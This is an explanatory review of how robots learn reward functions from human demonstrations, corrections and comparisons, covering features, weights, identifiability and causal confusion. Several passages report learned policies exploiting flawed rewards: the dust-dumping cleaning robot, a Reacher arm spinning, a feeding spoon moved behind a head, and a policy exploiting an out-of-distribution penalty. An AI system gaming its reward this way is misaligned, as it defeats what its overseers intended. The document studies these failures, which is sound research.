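# Learning robot reward functions from human feedback: features, weights, and whether to learn them together

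## Rewards, features, weights and human feedback

Reward learning is a branch of robotics in which a robot infers a reward function from what a person does or chooses. The reward function gives each state of the world, or each complete run of a task, a number for how good it is for the person, and the robot then searches for the motion with the highest number. Researchers want robots to learn this function because hand-written ones go wrong easily. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023; presented at a human-robot interaction conference in March 2024), a survey of over 100 papers, repeats a standard warning that a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects does best by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again.

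A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a person sitting nearby. Its owner wants the coffee to reach the other end of the table, and she wants the mug kept upright, low over the table, and away from the laptop and the person. She has never written these preferences down, and they can conflict, since the path furthest from the laptop may run closest to the person.

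### States, trajectories and the reward

A state is a description of the scene at one instant. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) simulate almost exactly this scene and describe each state with 97 numbers, which give the positions and orientations of the arm's joints and the objects. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through during the task. Each of their trajectories has 21 states, so it takes about 2,000 numbers to describe one trip of the mug past the laptop.

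Hardly any of those numbers matter to the owner as they stand. She has no opinion on the height of the arm's third joint. She does have one on the distance between mug and laptop, which is a feature: a measurable aspect of a state or trajectory that may matter to the person. The whole set of features on which a reward rests is the representation, written φ, so that φ(s) is the short list of feature values in state s. For the coffee task it might hold the horizontal distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the tilt of the mug and the horizontal distance to the person. The weights, written θ, are the numbers that say how much each feature counts. Put together, they give the reward of a trajectory τ:

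R(τ) = Σ θ · φ(s), summed over all states s in τ

The dot means multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding the products. Since the weights are the same in every state, the robot can get the same reward by totaling each feature along the trajectory first and then applying the weights once, R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the list of totals. Combining features by weights is called the aggregation step.

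The reward does not have to be a weighted sum of the features. The owner may not care about the laptop beyond 30 centimetres, or may mind tilt only when the mug is full. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, allow for a neural network in place of the sum, and observe that the choice of features limits which rewards the robot can learn either way. There is some evidence that a weighted sum is too simple for real people. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, took 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm during pick-and-place tasks, and fitted both a weighted sum and a small neural network to the same features. They then used each to guess where the person wanted the object to go. The network did better in all six variants. In the best one, the error, measured as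 the divergence between the guessed and the correct distribution over goals, fell from 1.57 to 0.07. They did not use the learned functions to control a robot, so we don't know whether the network would also make a robot behave better. The weighted sum remains the usual choice where data is scarce, because it has few numbers to fit.

### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

In a demonstration, the owner shows the robot the task by guiding its arm with her hands or by remote control. Inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A demonstration carries a lot of information, because the owner has in effect picked one trajectory out of all those the arm could have followed, and every feature played some part in that choice. But it is only a rough guide to what she wants, because arms with many joints are hard to steer and people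 do not always demonstrate the behaviour they would like from the robot. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

A correction is a push that a person gives the robot during a task, such as moving its arm aside when it heads over a laptop. Robot controllers traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance and returned to the old path once the person let go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat it as evidence of what the person wants. How much the robot may infer from it is less settled. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe two readings found in earlier work. In the first, the robot bends its planned path smoothly through the point to which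 the person pushed it, and assumes she prefers the result to that of any other push she could have made. In the second, more modest reading, it assumes only that she prefers the new path to the old one. Wang and Fitzgerald adopt the second reading because a correction may be no more than an acceptable way out of a bad position. They also use the timing of the push, assuming that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse to the person until she stepped in. This assumption gave the best forecasts of when a person would intervene.

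In a comparison, the robot shows two trajectories and the owner picks the better one. This takes her little effort, but each answer provides at most one bit of information. Comparisons can be precise because the robot can choose a pair that resolves a particular uncertainty. However, the two trajectories must differ enough for a person to notice. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question divides the range of speeds well, but no passenger can answer it. Their own method uses demonstrations to learn the reward roughly and then comparisons to refine it, and they prove that this order is more efficient.

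Jeon and colleagues show how comparisons, demonstrations and corrections differ on a small grid where a robot must reach a goal and may cross a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal rules out every reward on which crossing the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration also rules out the rewards on which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have gone elsewhere and did not. A correction falls between the two, because it is informative about the rug in the same way as the demonstration, but every corrected path still ends at the goal.

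All of this feedback concerns the whole reward at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that when a person drags the arm away from the laptop, she also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been her reason. She also cannot express some preferences by moving the robot. If she wants a cup on the table kept apart from the laptop, moving the arm does not change the distance between them.

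### A model of imperfect choices

People make slips, so the robot needs a model of how choices relate to rewards when the choices are imperfect. The usual one goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

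p(τ | θ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′)), summed over all possible trajectories τ′

A trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. The number β, which was added to the formula later, sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best trajectory. To learn from demonstrations, the robot looks for the weights that make those demonstrations most probable. For a robot arm, the sum in the denominator covers too many trajectories to compute, so Peng and colleagues, like others, estimate it from a sample.

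Ziebart and colleagues chose this form because, among the distributions that match the demonstrations' average feature totals, it adds no preference beyond what those totals require. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming a person whose choices only need to be close enough to the best on average. Neither derivation is evidence that people err this way. The model assumes that mistakes depend only on reward, but Bıyık and colleagues cite work in which people were consistently too cautious or too bold in risky situations, a bias that more data will not average out.

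When there are only two options, the same model becomes the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose the arm offers the owner a four-state straight path over the laptop and a six-state detour. The reward depends on three features: closeness to the laptop (from 0 for far away to 1 for directly above it), closeness to the person on the same scale, and the number of steps. The figures are invented.

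| | Closeness to laptop, total | Closeness to person, total | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | |
| Straight path | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4 | −4 − 1 − 2 = −7 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 | −1 − 1 − 3 = −5 |

The detour's reward is higher by 2. With β = 1, the owner picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If she did not care about the laptop (a weight of 0), the detour's reward would be −4 and the other path's −3, and she would pick the detour with probability 1 / (1 + e), or only about 0.27. If the robot considered the two cases equally likely before seeing her choose the detour, it should now put about 77% on the case in which she cares about the laptop. It has learned nothing about the weight she gives the person at the table, because both paths come equally close to him and that weight cancels out of the difference in reward.

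### Two questions in one estimate

The calculation took for granted that the robot already had a feature for closeness to the laptop. In general it has to settle two things, which *What Matters to You?* (2023) states for robots that work from camera images: which representation to use, and which reward to optimise. In plainer words, what matters, and how much? Peng and colleagues write the ideal answer as a single estimate,

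θ*, φ* = argmax over θ and φ of p(φ, θ | data)

that is, the pair of weights and features that is most probable given everything the person has shown or chosen. If φ is fixed, only a handful of numbers remain to be found, and Ziebart and colleagues show that in a world without random outcomes their search for the weights is a convex problem, with no false peaks to get stuck on. If φ is open as well, the robot is searching among all functions that turn 97 numbers into a short list, and many different pairs of θ and φ can fit the same few demonstrations.

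For years designers avoided the harder search by listing the features themselves. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, wanted to learn the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The road data already recorded each segment's type, speed and number of lanes, which together with the kinds of turn gave 22 features. The reward therefore needed only 22 weights and a fixed cost per segment, rather than hundreds of thousands of separate segment rewards. On held-out trips, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, against 72.4% for a model that took the fastest route. A reward built on features also carries over to new places with the same features, an advantage that *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) credits to this line of early work.

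No such database exists for a kitchen table. The designer does not know which objects will be on it or how their owners feel about them, and a person who asks the robot to bring coffee does not mention laptops or tilt. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues note that even a feature the designer thinks of may take long trial and error to define. They consider an exhaustive list of features impossible for most real-world tasks.

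### How a feature set can be wrong

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper on repairing feature sets through spoken or written corrections, distinguishes three faults.

The robot's features may be incomplete. If the arm has no laptop feature, no set of weights will make it avoid the laptop. It will also misinterpret the owner's choices. In the comparison above, she chose a path that is longer and, by the arm's features, no better in any other way, so the arm must either treat her choice as a mistake or infer that she likes long paths.

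The feature set may be too large. Suppose it includes the distance to a bowl, which she does not care about, and the arm happened to stay clear of the bowl too in her one demonstration. The robot may then give weight to this spurious feature and take needless detours around the bowl the next day.

A feature may also be too specific or too general. An owner who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" probably wants the robot to keep coffee away from her phone too. A robot that tracks only laptops passes every test with a laptop on the table but still carries coffee over the phone.

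These faults do different amounts of harm. In small grid worlds, the same paper tested a method that can only add features, scoring it from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best. The method scored 1.00 when a feature was missing, 0.95 when there was a superfluous one, and 0.59 when a feature was too narrow. A superfluous feature did more harm when another feature was missing, with the score falling to 0.59.

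### Requirements for a good representation

The survey by Bobu, Peng and colleagues traces such failures to one cause, a mismatch between the robot's representation and the one the person uses when she judges its behaviour. They ask four things of a representation. It should capture everything relevant to the task, and nothing irrelevant. People should be able to teach it with little time and effort. And it should be open to interpretation, so that a person can find out what the robot is attending to. The first three go into a score for how well the two representations align:

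alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀ φ_robot − φ_human‖² − λ · (number of dimensions of φ_robot)

The sum runs over all sequences of states, which the human and the robot each perceive through their own senses. The matrix F is a linear map from the robot's features to an approximation of the human's, and any remaining difference counts as error. The last term adds a penalty λ, set by the designer, for each dimension the robot keeps.

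The survey uses the restriction to linear maps to express ease of teaching. Suppose the robot's representation is the raw coordinates of the mug and laptop. These coordinates determine the distance between the two objects, but distance is not a linear function of them, so F cannot recover it, and the robot would need many examples to learn the nonlinear relationship. If the distance itself is a feature, one number is enough. An incomplete feature set scores worse on the first term, as does a set that covers laptops but not phones. A set that is too large scores worse on the second term, which counts dimensions and penalizes useful and useless ones equally.

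A robot in a home cannot compute this score, because φ_human is in the owner's head, and the survey acknowledges that it offers no practical way to solve the problem. The survey uses the formula to compare existing approaches and finds that better structure requires human effort in every case. Learning from raw input requires collecting enough varied demonstrations to outweigh the coincidences, while someone has to build an explicit feature set and extend it when it falls short. The survey favours a third approach, in which people give the robot input about the representation itself before they teach it any task.

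## Why features and weights are hard to learn from the same data

A robot that learns both features and weights from one person's feedback faces two kinds of ambiguity. First, many different rewards fit the same feedback, and learning the wrong one can make the robot spill coffee on a laptop. Second, many combinations of features and weights produce the same reward. The robot behaves the same whichever combination it learns, so the choice causes problems only when someone reuses the features for another person or task.

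### One reward, many sets of features

Suppose the coffee robot uses two features, both on a scale from 0 to 1: the mug's distance from the laptop, d, and how upright the mug is, t. The owner cares only about the laptop. Her weights are (2, 0), so the reward is 2d. A second robot has learned the features d + t and d − t instead. If it gives each a weight of 1, its reward is (d + t) + (d − t) = 2d, so both robots assign the same reward to any given trajectory.

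The trick works with any invertible matrix A. Replace the features φ by Aφ and the weights θ by the inverse transpose of A times θ, and the two changes cancel:

(A⁻ᵀ θ) · (A φ) = θᵀ A⁻¹ A φ = θ · φ

In the noisily rational model, the probability of a choice depends only on rewards, so the two robots can't be distinguished using the owner's feedback, however much she gives. This doesn't matter while she is the only user, because both robots plan the same motions. The alignment score in the survey by Bobu, Peng and colleagues is also the same for both, because its linear map F can undo the mixing.

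Problems begin when a housemate uses the robot. He doesn't mind about the laptop but wants the cup upright, so his reward is 2t. On the features d + t and d − t, his weights are (1, −1), and the robot has to learn equal and opposite weights for d to cancel. If it learns (1, −0.8), the reward becomes 0.2d + 1.8t, and the robot makes unnecessary detours around the laptop. Training on the owner's feedback might also shrink the tilt feature a hundredfold, which would make no difference to her because her weight on it is 0. The housemate would then need a weight of 200 instead of 2, and a learner that penalizes large weights will not reach 200 from a few comparisons. Or the robot may keep only the feature d, which is enough to reproduce the owner's reward but cannot represent the housemate's preference for an upright cup.

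Fixing the weights in advance can reduce this freedom. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does this for several tasks at once. Its reward is also a product φ(τ) · θ, but θ comes from a language model that turns a written task description, such as "push the larger cube", into a list of numbers. The method trains only the encoder φ, which all the tasks share. Any matrix that mixes the features without changing the reward must then leave every task's θ unchanged, so each new kind of task rules out more of these matrices. However, fixed weights do not help if the larger cube is red in every training example, because size and colour then predict the person's choices equally well and the encoder can learn either.

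### Different rewards that fit the same choices

This ambiguity arises even when the features are known and fixed. Suppose the robot has the plain features d and t and shows the owner three pairs of trajectories, A and B. In each pair, the trajectory that stays further from the laptop also keeps the cup more upright, and by the same amount. The differences in the two features, A minus B, are (0.4, 0.4), (−0.2, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.6). She picks A, then B, then A. The Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 gives the following probabilities that she picks A:

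| Weights (laptop, tilt) | (0.4, 0.4) | (−0.2, −0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) | New pair (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| (0, 2) | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

All three sets of weights give her actual choices a joint probability of about 0.32. But they rank the new pair differently, in which A stays further from the laptop and tips the cup more. The robot would take A with the first set, take B with the second, and be indifferent with the third.

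When both features differ by the same amount x, the reward differs by x(θ₁ + θ₂), so the comparisons give information only about the sum of the weights. Even the weights (10, −8), which describe an owner who likes her cup on its side, fit as well as the other candidates. A thousand more comparisons of this kind would let the robot estimate the sum more precisely, but not the individual weights. If the robot held some of them out as a test, all the candidates would score equally well.

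A general preference for simple rewards does not solve the problem. Many learners penalize the squared weights, and among weights that sum to 2, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares. Such a learner therefore attributes half of the owner's concern to the tilt without any evidence. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights, often used to push unneeded weights to zero, is 2 for all three sets in the table, so it cannot distinguish them.

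The robot needs feedback on a case where the two features don't change together, such as the new pair. If the robot considered the three sets of weights equally likely and the owner picks A, it should now put about 49% on (2, 0), 33% on (1, 1) and 18% on (0, 2). Five such answers in a row would raise (2, 0) to about 86%. A demonstration in a scene where the arm can clear the laptop only by tipping the cup would serve the same purpose. The owner could also tell the robot that tilt does not matter, which is what a relevance mask records. Then θ₂ is 0, and because the old comparisons show that the weights sum to 2, θ₁ is 2.

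There are more candidates when the robot also has to learn the features. From the same three comparisons, an encoder could learn a feature for d + t, or for how slowly the arm moves if the slow trajectories happened to be the safe ones. It could also learn a feature that equals d on the six trajectories but differs from d everywhere else. Deep IRL, which trains a neural network to compute the reward directly from the state, searches this whole range of candidates.

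### What unlimited data would determine

The robot in the example has too little variety in its data, but theorists have also studied which rewards even unlimited data could not rule out. They describe behaviour by a policy, a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large and includes useless rewards, such as one that is zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, which a linear program can find quickly. They called this a heuristic, and it isn't guaranteed to pick the reward the person has in mind.

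Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open when a person acts with some randomness. Their person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. This is the noisily rational model applied to single actions, with λ in place of 1/β. Suppose an observer knows these probabilities π(a|s) perfectly, and also knows T(s′|s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The observer can then choose any function v that gives each state a number, and the reward

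f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′

will produce precisely the observed behaviour. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A count of unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only 400 independent facts, and 100 numbers remain free.

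At each step, the terms with v add v for the current state and subtract the expected v of the next one. Over a long run, everything cancels except v for the starting state. But the subtracted amounts depend on the transition probabilities of the observed environment. In another environment the terms no longer cancel, and two rewards that explained the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour. Cao and colleagues trace the difficulty to Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of future states. The owner may move the mug left because that state is good in itself, or because of the states she can reach from it.

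They also prove that if two people share a reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics or with different discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. In practice, the observer can only estimate the policies, and if the environments are too similar, small errors in these estimates cause large errors in the inferred reward.

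Comparisons can reveal more about the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume a noisily rational person who answers unlimited questions. If the robot can ask about any two pieces of trajectory, down to single steps, the answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. If it can only ask about complete trajectories from a starting state, some rewards that are given at one step and taken back at another remain undetected.

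A person who sometimes makes mistakes is more informative in this setting than one who never does. If the owner picks trajectory A in 69% of many trials, the robot can infer that A's reward is 0.8 higher. If she always picks the better trajectory, the robot learns which one is better but not by how much. The argument depends on the exact form of the noise in her choices, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the difference.

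They also found that the remaining ambiguity mostly doesn't matter for a robot that computes the best policy for the environment it learned in, except when it learned from error-free comparisons and outcomes are random. The ambiguity matters much more when the environment changes. They prove that if the reward may depend on the next state as well as the action, demonstrations put almost no constraint on the reward of actions whose consequences have changed. Adding another kind of feedback from the same environment may not help much, since most kinds appear to leave similar ambiguities. Data from several environments looks more promising.

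The theorems leave out much of what makes the coffee example hard. With unlimited comparisons of all possible pieces of trajectory, the owner would see pairs in which laptop distance and tilt vary separately, and the ambiguity would disappear. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data sets are often small and that real people are unlikely to match the assumed model. The theorems also treat the reward as a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features makes fitting easier but does not significantly change the problem. That may be true of the ambiguity they study, but a robot with little data relies on features to score states it has not been shown, and a table gives no score for those states.

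### High accuracy and failed tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022, published in 2023), Tien, He and colleagues used three simulated tasks to test what happens when comparisons are plentiful but not unlimited. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

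Each task had a hand-written reward function, which the researchers treated as the true one. They trained an expert policy on it and produced trajectories of varying quality by replacing some of the expert's actions with random ones. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 trajectories and used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons. The researchers then ran a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, for a million steps to maximize the learned reward. For comparison, they trained policies on the true reward. The accuracy in the table is the share of 1,770 new pairs, from 60 new trajectories, that the learned reward ranked correctly.

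| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The failure came from the learned reward, not from the trial-and-error search used to optimize it. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124. Under the true reward, the same two policies scored −27 and 129, respectively.

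The error in Feeding comes from the sign of one network input, the difference in position between spoon and mouth along one axis. The true reward depends on the distance, so it should rise until the difference reaches zero and fall again on the other side. But most training trajectories approach the mouth from the front, where the difference is negative. In an invented example, as the spoon moves from −20 cm to −10 cm to 0, it gets closer and its reward goes up. A rule that higher numbers are better fits this data almost as well as a rule that smaller distances are better, but at +10 cm, behind the person's head, only the distance rule is right. The network had learned something close to the higher-number rule, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head, past it and behind it.

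The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network learned a small positive weight for it. A spinning arm moves far faster than any in that data, so even this small weight made the learned reward for spinning higher than for reaching the target.

Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds. In Reacher this improved performance drastically, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of these distractors left in. In Feeding it did not help, because the main error concerned the position of the spoon, which does affect the true reward. A relevance mask could therefore have helped in Reacher but not in Feeding.

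A further problem in Itch Scratching was that the network did not learn how the reward combines contact at the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force. It received all the necessary measurements, but still failed with more data, more capacity and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once the researchers gave it a ready-made feature for whether a scratch had taken place. Missing inputs also caused failures. When the researchers hid the state of the food in Feeding, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and success fell from 0.973 to 0.040. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden, so the robot needed that information to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

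Accuracy on held-out pairs does not reveal these failures because the pairs come from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. Few of them, if any, show a spoon behind a head, so a reward that is wrong there has almost no effect on accuracy. The search for the best policy then favours states where the learned reward is highest, which are often states where data is absent and the errors are large. In one test, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training states, but further from it on the states that the search visited. In another, with simulated human errors, networks with an accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than networks trained on less data with an accuracy of 0.985.

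The Feeding result is the least firm of the three. Success rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with the full set, and larger networks trained on the full set did better still. In Reacher and Itch Scratching, success stayed at or below 0.1 at every dataset size. In an additional task, where a simulated animal has to run, the learned reward was roughly correct with 7,140 or more comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

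All of these comparisons between trajectories were synthetic, so the study does not show how often the same failures would occur with real people. The labels in the main experiment contained no human error, so human error cannot explain the failures there. Adding simulated errors generally made the results worse.

### Can wider data remove the confusion?

Deliberately collecting informative examples could fix a shortage of them, but feedback rarely comes from a planned experiment. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes how developers of language models often collect comparisons as they arise, when a user types a query, sees two answers and picks one. A robot collects feedback the same way when it asks its owner about whatever trajectories it happens to produce.

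Tien and colleagues tried to get the missing examples from the robot's own mistakes. After each round of training, they took ten trajectories from the newest policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and continued training the reward and the policy. In this experiment, which they call preliminary, the test error was very low after 50 rounds, but the robot still behaved poorly. They also tried penalizing the robot for leaving the region covered by the data, but it found ways to exploit the penalty as well.

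In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied how to choose comparisons from a fixed collection of trajectories. They built six small grid worlds with misleading cues. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves, so in trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water marks success. A network that rewards still water will also reward the agent for standing idle anywhere. In the other three, the goal or the object to fetch has its usual place or colour in 90% of the training scenes but can have any place or colour in the test scenes.

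Chen and colleagues' method keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the trajectory whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the network, then asks for enough comparisons to place it in the list, which also shows how it compares with every other trajectory there. In a grid with lava to avoid, the method's average return over five runs was 17.65, compared with 8.70 for ordinary comparison learning. Choosing individual pairs for their information, without the list, often made no measurable difference, and in the simplest grid it did worse than ordinary learning (7.33 against 12.90). All the methods failed on a task with doors, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence for their method as not particularly strong. The method also needs counterexamples to be in the collection already, because if every trajectory that stopped had stopped at the goal, no ranking could separate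 the goal from the still water.

An experiment on a real robot provides some evidence, though the robot learned a policy directly from demonstrations instead of learning a reward. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot pulled a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each appeared more often with one background colour. The method estimates which demonstrations cause failures and removes them. Here it removed demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of a white background, which left the data better balanced, and the robot then succeeded in 84% of its attempts. A rival method, which trained a classifier to tell failed states from successful ones, attributed the failures to the book on top instead of the background.

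The experiments by Hwang and colleagues let us compare the effect of more data with that of more varied data. A simulated robot has to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube is always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. The test swaps the colours. When the network received the state of the scene as numbers and learned from comparisons of a single task, its accuracy for picking fell from 0.980 to 0.540, which is close to chance. With camera images, it fell from 0.833 to 0.167. A score this far below one half means that the network had learned to choose by colour and usually chose the wrong cube.

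Doubling the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods that learned from two tasks without separating size from other cues. Training on all four tasks together helped more, because the link between size and colour differs from task to task. These are the accuracies from images after the colour swap:

| Training data | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
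| Comparisons from one task | 0.167 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.053 |
| Comparisons from four tasks | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |
| Comparisons from four tasks, with reasons | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

In the last row, each comparison comes with a sentence that explains the choice, "the cube is larger". The language model turns this sentence into a direction ψ in the space of features. The method splits the features of each trajectory into the part that lies along ψ and the remainder:

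φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

It then trains the encoder so that the first part alone explains the choice, while the remainder contributes the same reward to both trajectories. In the coffee example, a reason such as "it stays away from the laptop" refers to the first feature, laptop distance. That feature alone must then explain her choices, so the learned weights are (2, 0).

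This strictness can make the robot ignore a real preference. If an owner with the weights (1.5, 0.5) mentioned only the laptop, the robot would also learn (2, 0) and lose her milder concern about the cup. Hwang and colleagues therefore offer a looser version, in which the stated reason must outweigh the remainder but need not replace it. The looser version did better than the strict one when reasons varied from one comparison to the next. In two pushing tasks with misleading background colours, it scored 0.793 and 0.900 after the swap, against 0.713 and 0.760 for the strict version and 0.233 and 0.113 for plain comparisons. With numerical state inputs, the gains from reasons were smaller and less consistent, and in the pulling task plain comparisons from four tasks did slightly better than either version.

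Not every comparison needs a reason. The strict version still reached 0.783 in the picking task after the colour swap, with numerical inputs and reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons. But a program wrote all the reasons, and in the cube tasks they always named the true cause. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy or expensive to collect, and they have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

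## Methods that learn both at once

Tien and colleagues showed that joint learning can fail badly, but it only requires the owner to give feedback about the task. She does not have to know what a feature is, list everything that matters to her, or teach the robot each item. The robot can also learn aspects of the task that she would find hard to name.

Joint learning also avoids a weakness of fixed feature sets. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated 500 people whose rewards depended on three features, but gave the robot only two of those features. With Bıyık and colleagues' method, the robot's behaviour got worse over ten comparisons because it attributed every answer to the two features it had. A robot that can learn new features from the same answers can attribute answers to those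 features too.

### Features built from demonstrations

The first methods kept the weighted sum and extended the list of features automatically. Ratliff and colleagues (2007) started with a reward over existing features and used a planner to find the best path under it. They then trained a classifier to distinguish places on this path from places on the demonstrated path, added its output to the reward as a new feature, and planned again. If the planned path crosses the laptop and the demonstrated path does not, the new feature will reflect some difference between the paths, but not necessarily the laptop.

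Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) built features as logical combinations of simple yes-or-no tests, such as "the mug is full and above the laptop". Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first searches for a reward that makes the demonstrated actions optimal while staying close to what the current features can express. Then it fits a regression tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to this reward, and the branches become the new features. Choi and Kim (2013) used Bayesian inference. They defined a probability distribution over combinations of tests and their weights, without fixing the number of features in advance, and drew samples that explained the demonstrations well.

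Someone still had to supply the simple tests or raw measurements for all of these methods. If none of those tests or measurements concerned the laptop, no combination of them could produce a laptop feature.

### Deep inverse reinforcement learning

In deep IRL, one can think of the numbers in the reward network's last hidden layer as features and of its final layer as weights, but the same demonstrations determine both. The version by Wulfmeier and colleagues, first published in 2015 and applied to driving in 2016, repeats four steps:

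1. The network gives every state a reward.
2. A planner computes how often a noisily rational person with this reward would visit each state.
3. The algorithm subtracts these expected visits from the visits in the demonstrations.
4. It changes the network's parameters so that the reward rises where the difference is positive and falls where it is negative.

Suppose the demonstrations never pass above the laptop, but a person acting on the current reward would pass above it 0.6 times per trip on average. The difference is −0.6, so the update lowers the reward in that region. It can use any input that distinguishes the region from others, including the height of the arm's third joint.

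The second step requires a planner that can cover all the states, which is possible on a map but not for a robot arm with many joints. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) therefore estimated the expected visits from sampled motions. After each change to the reward, their method improves the policy that generates the samples, so new samples come from regions where the reward is currently high. They used it to teach a real arm to place dishes and pour.

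Later methods train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's and derive the reward from its output. The best known are generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2018). In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) note that such methods often need a lot of data and that their networks are hard to interpret or check.

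### One learned feature beside four written ones

A designer who knows some of the features can keep them and let a network learn the rest. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried this in a driving simulator, where a person chooses how a robot car should behave while another car changes lanes. They wrote four features by hand, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions, and added a fifth from a small neural network:

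r(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + θ₃φ₃(s) + θ₄φ₄(s) + θ₅φ_net(s)

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons. At this stage the program used only the written features. It picked two sets of weights that were plausible but clearly different and showed the best trajectory under each, which kept the options realistic. With an earlier method that picked the most informative pairs, people had to choose between crashing repeatedly and leaving the road to drive backwards.

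The researchers then trained the network on 70 of the answers and adjusted all five weights every 20 rounds. They repeated the training 40 times for each driver and kept the five networks that best predicted the other 30 answers. The final test used another 75 comparisons, which were the same for every driver.

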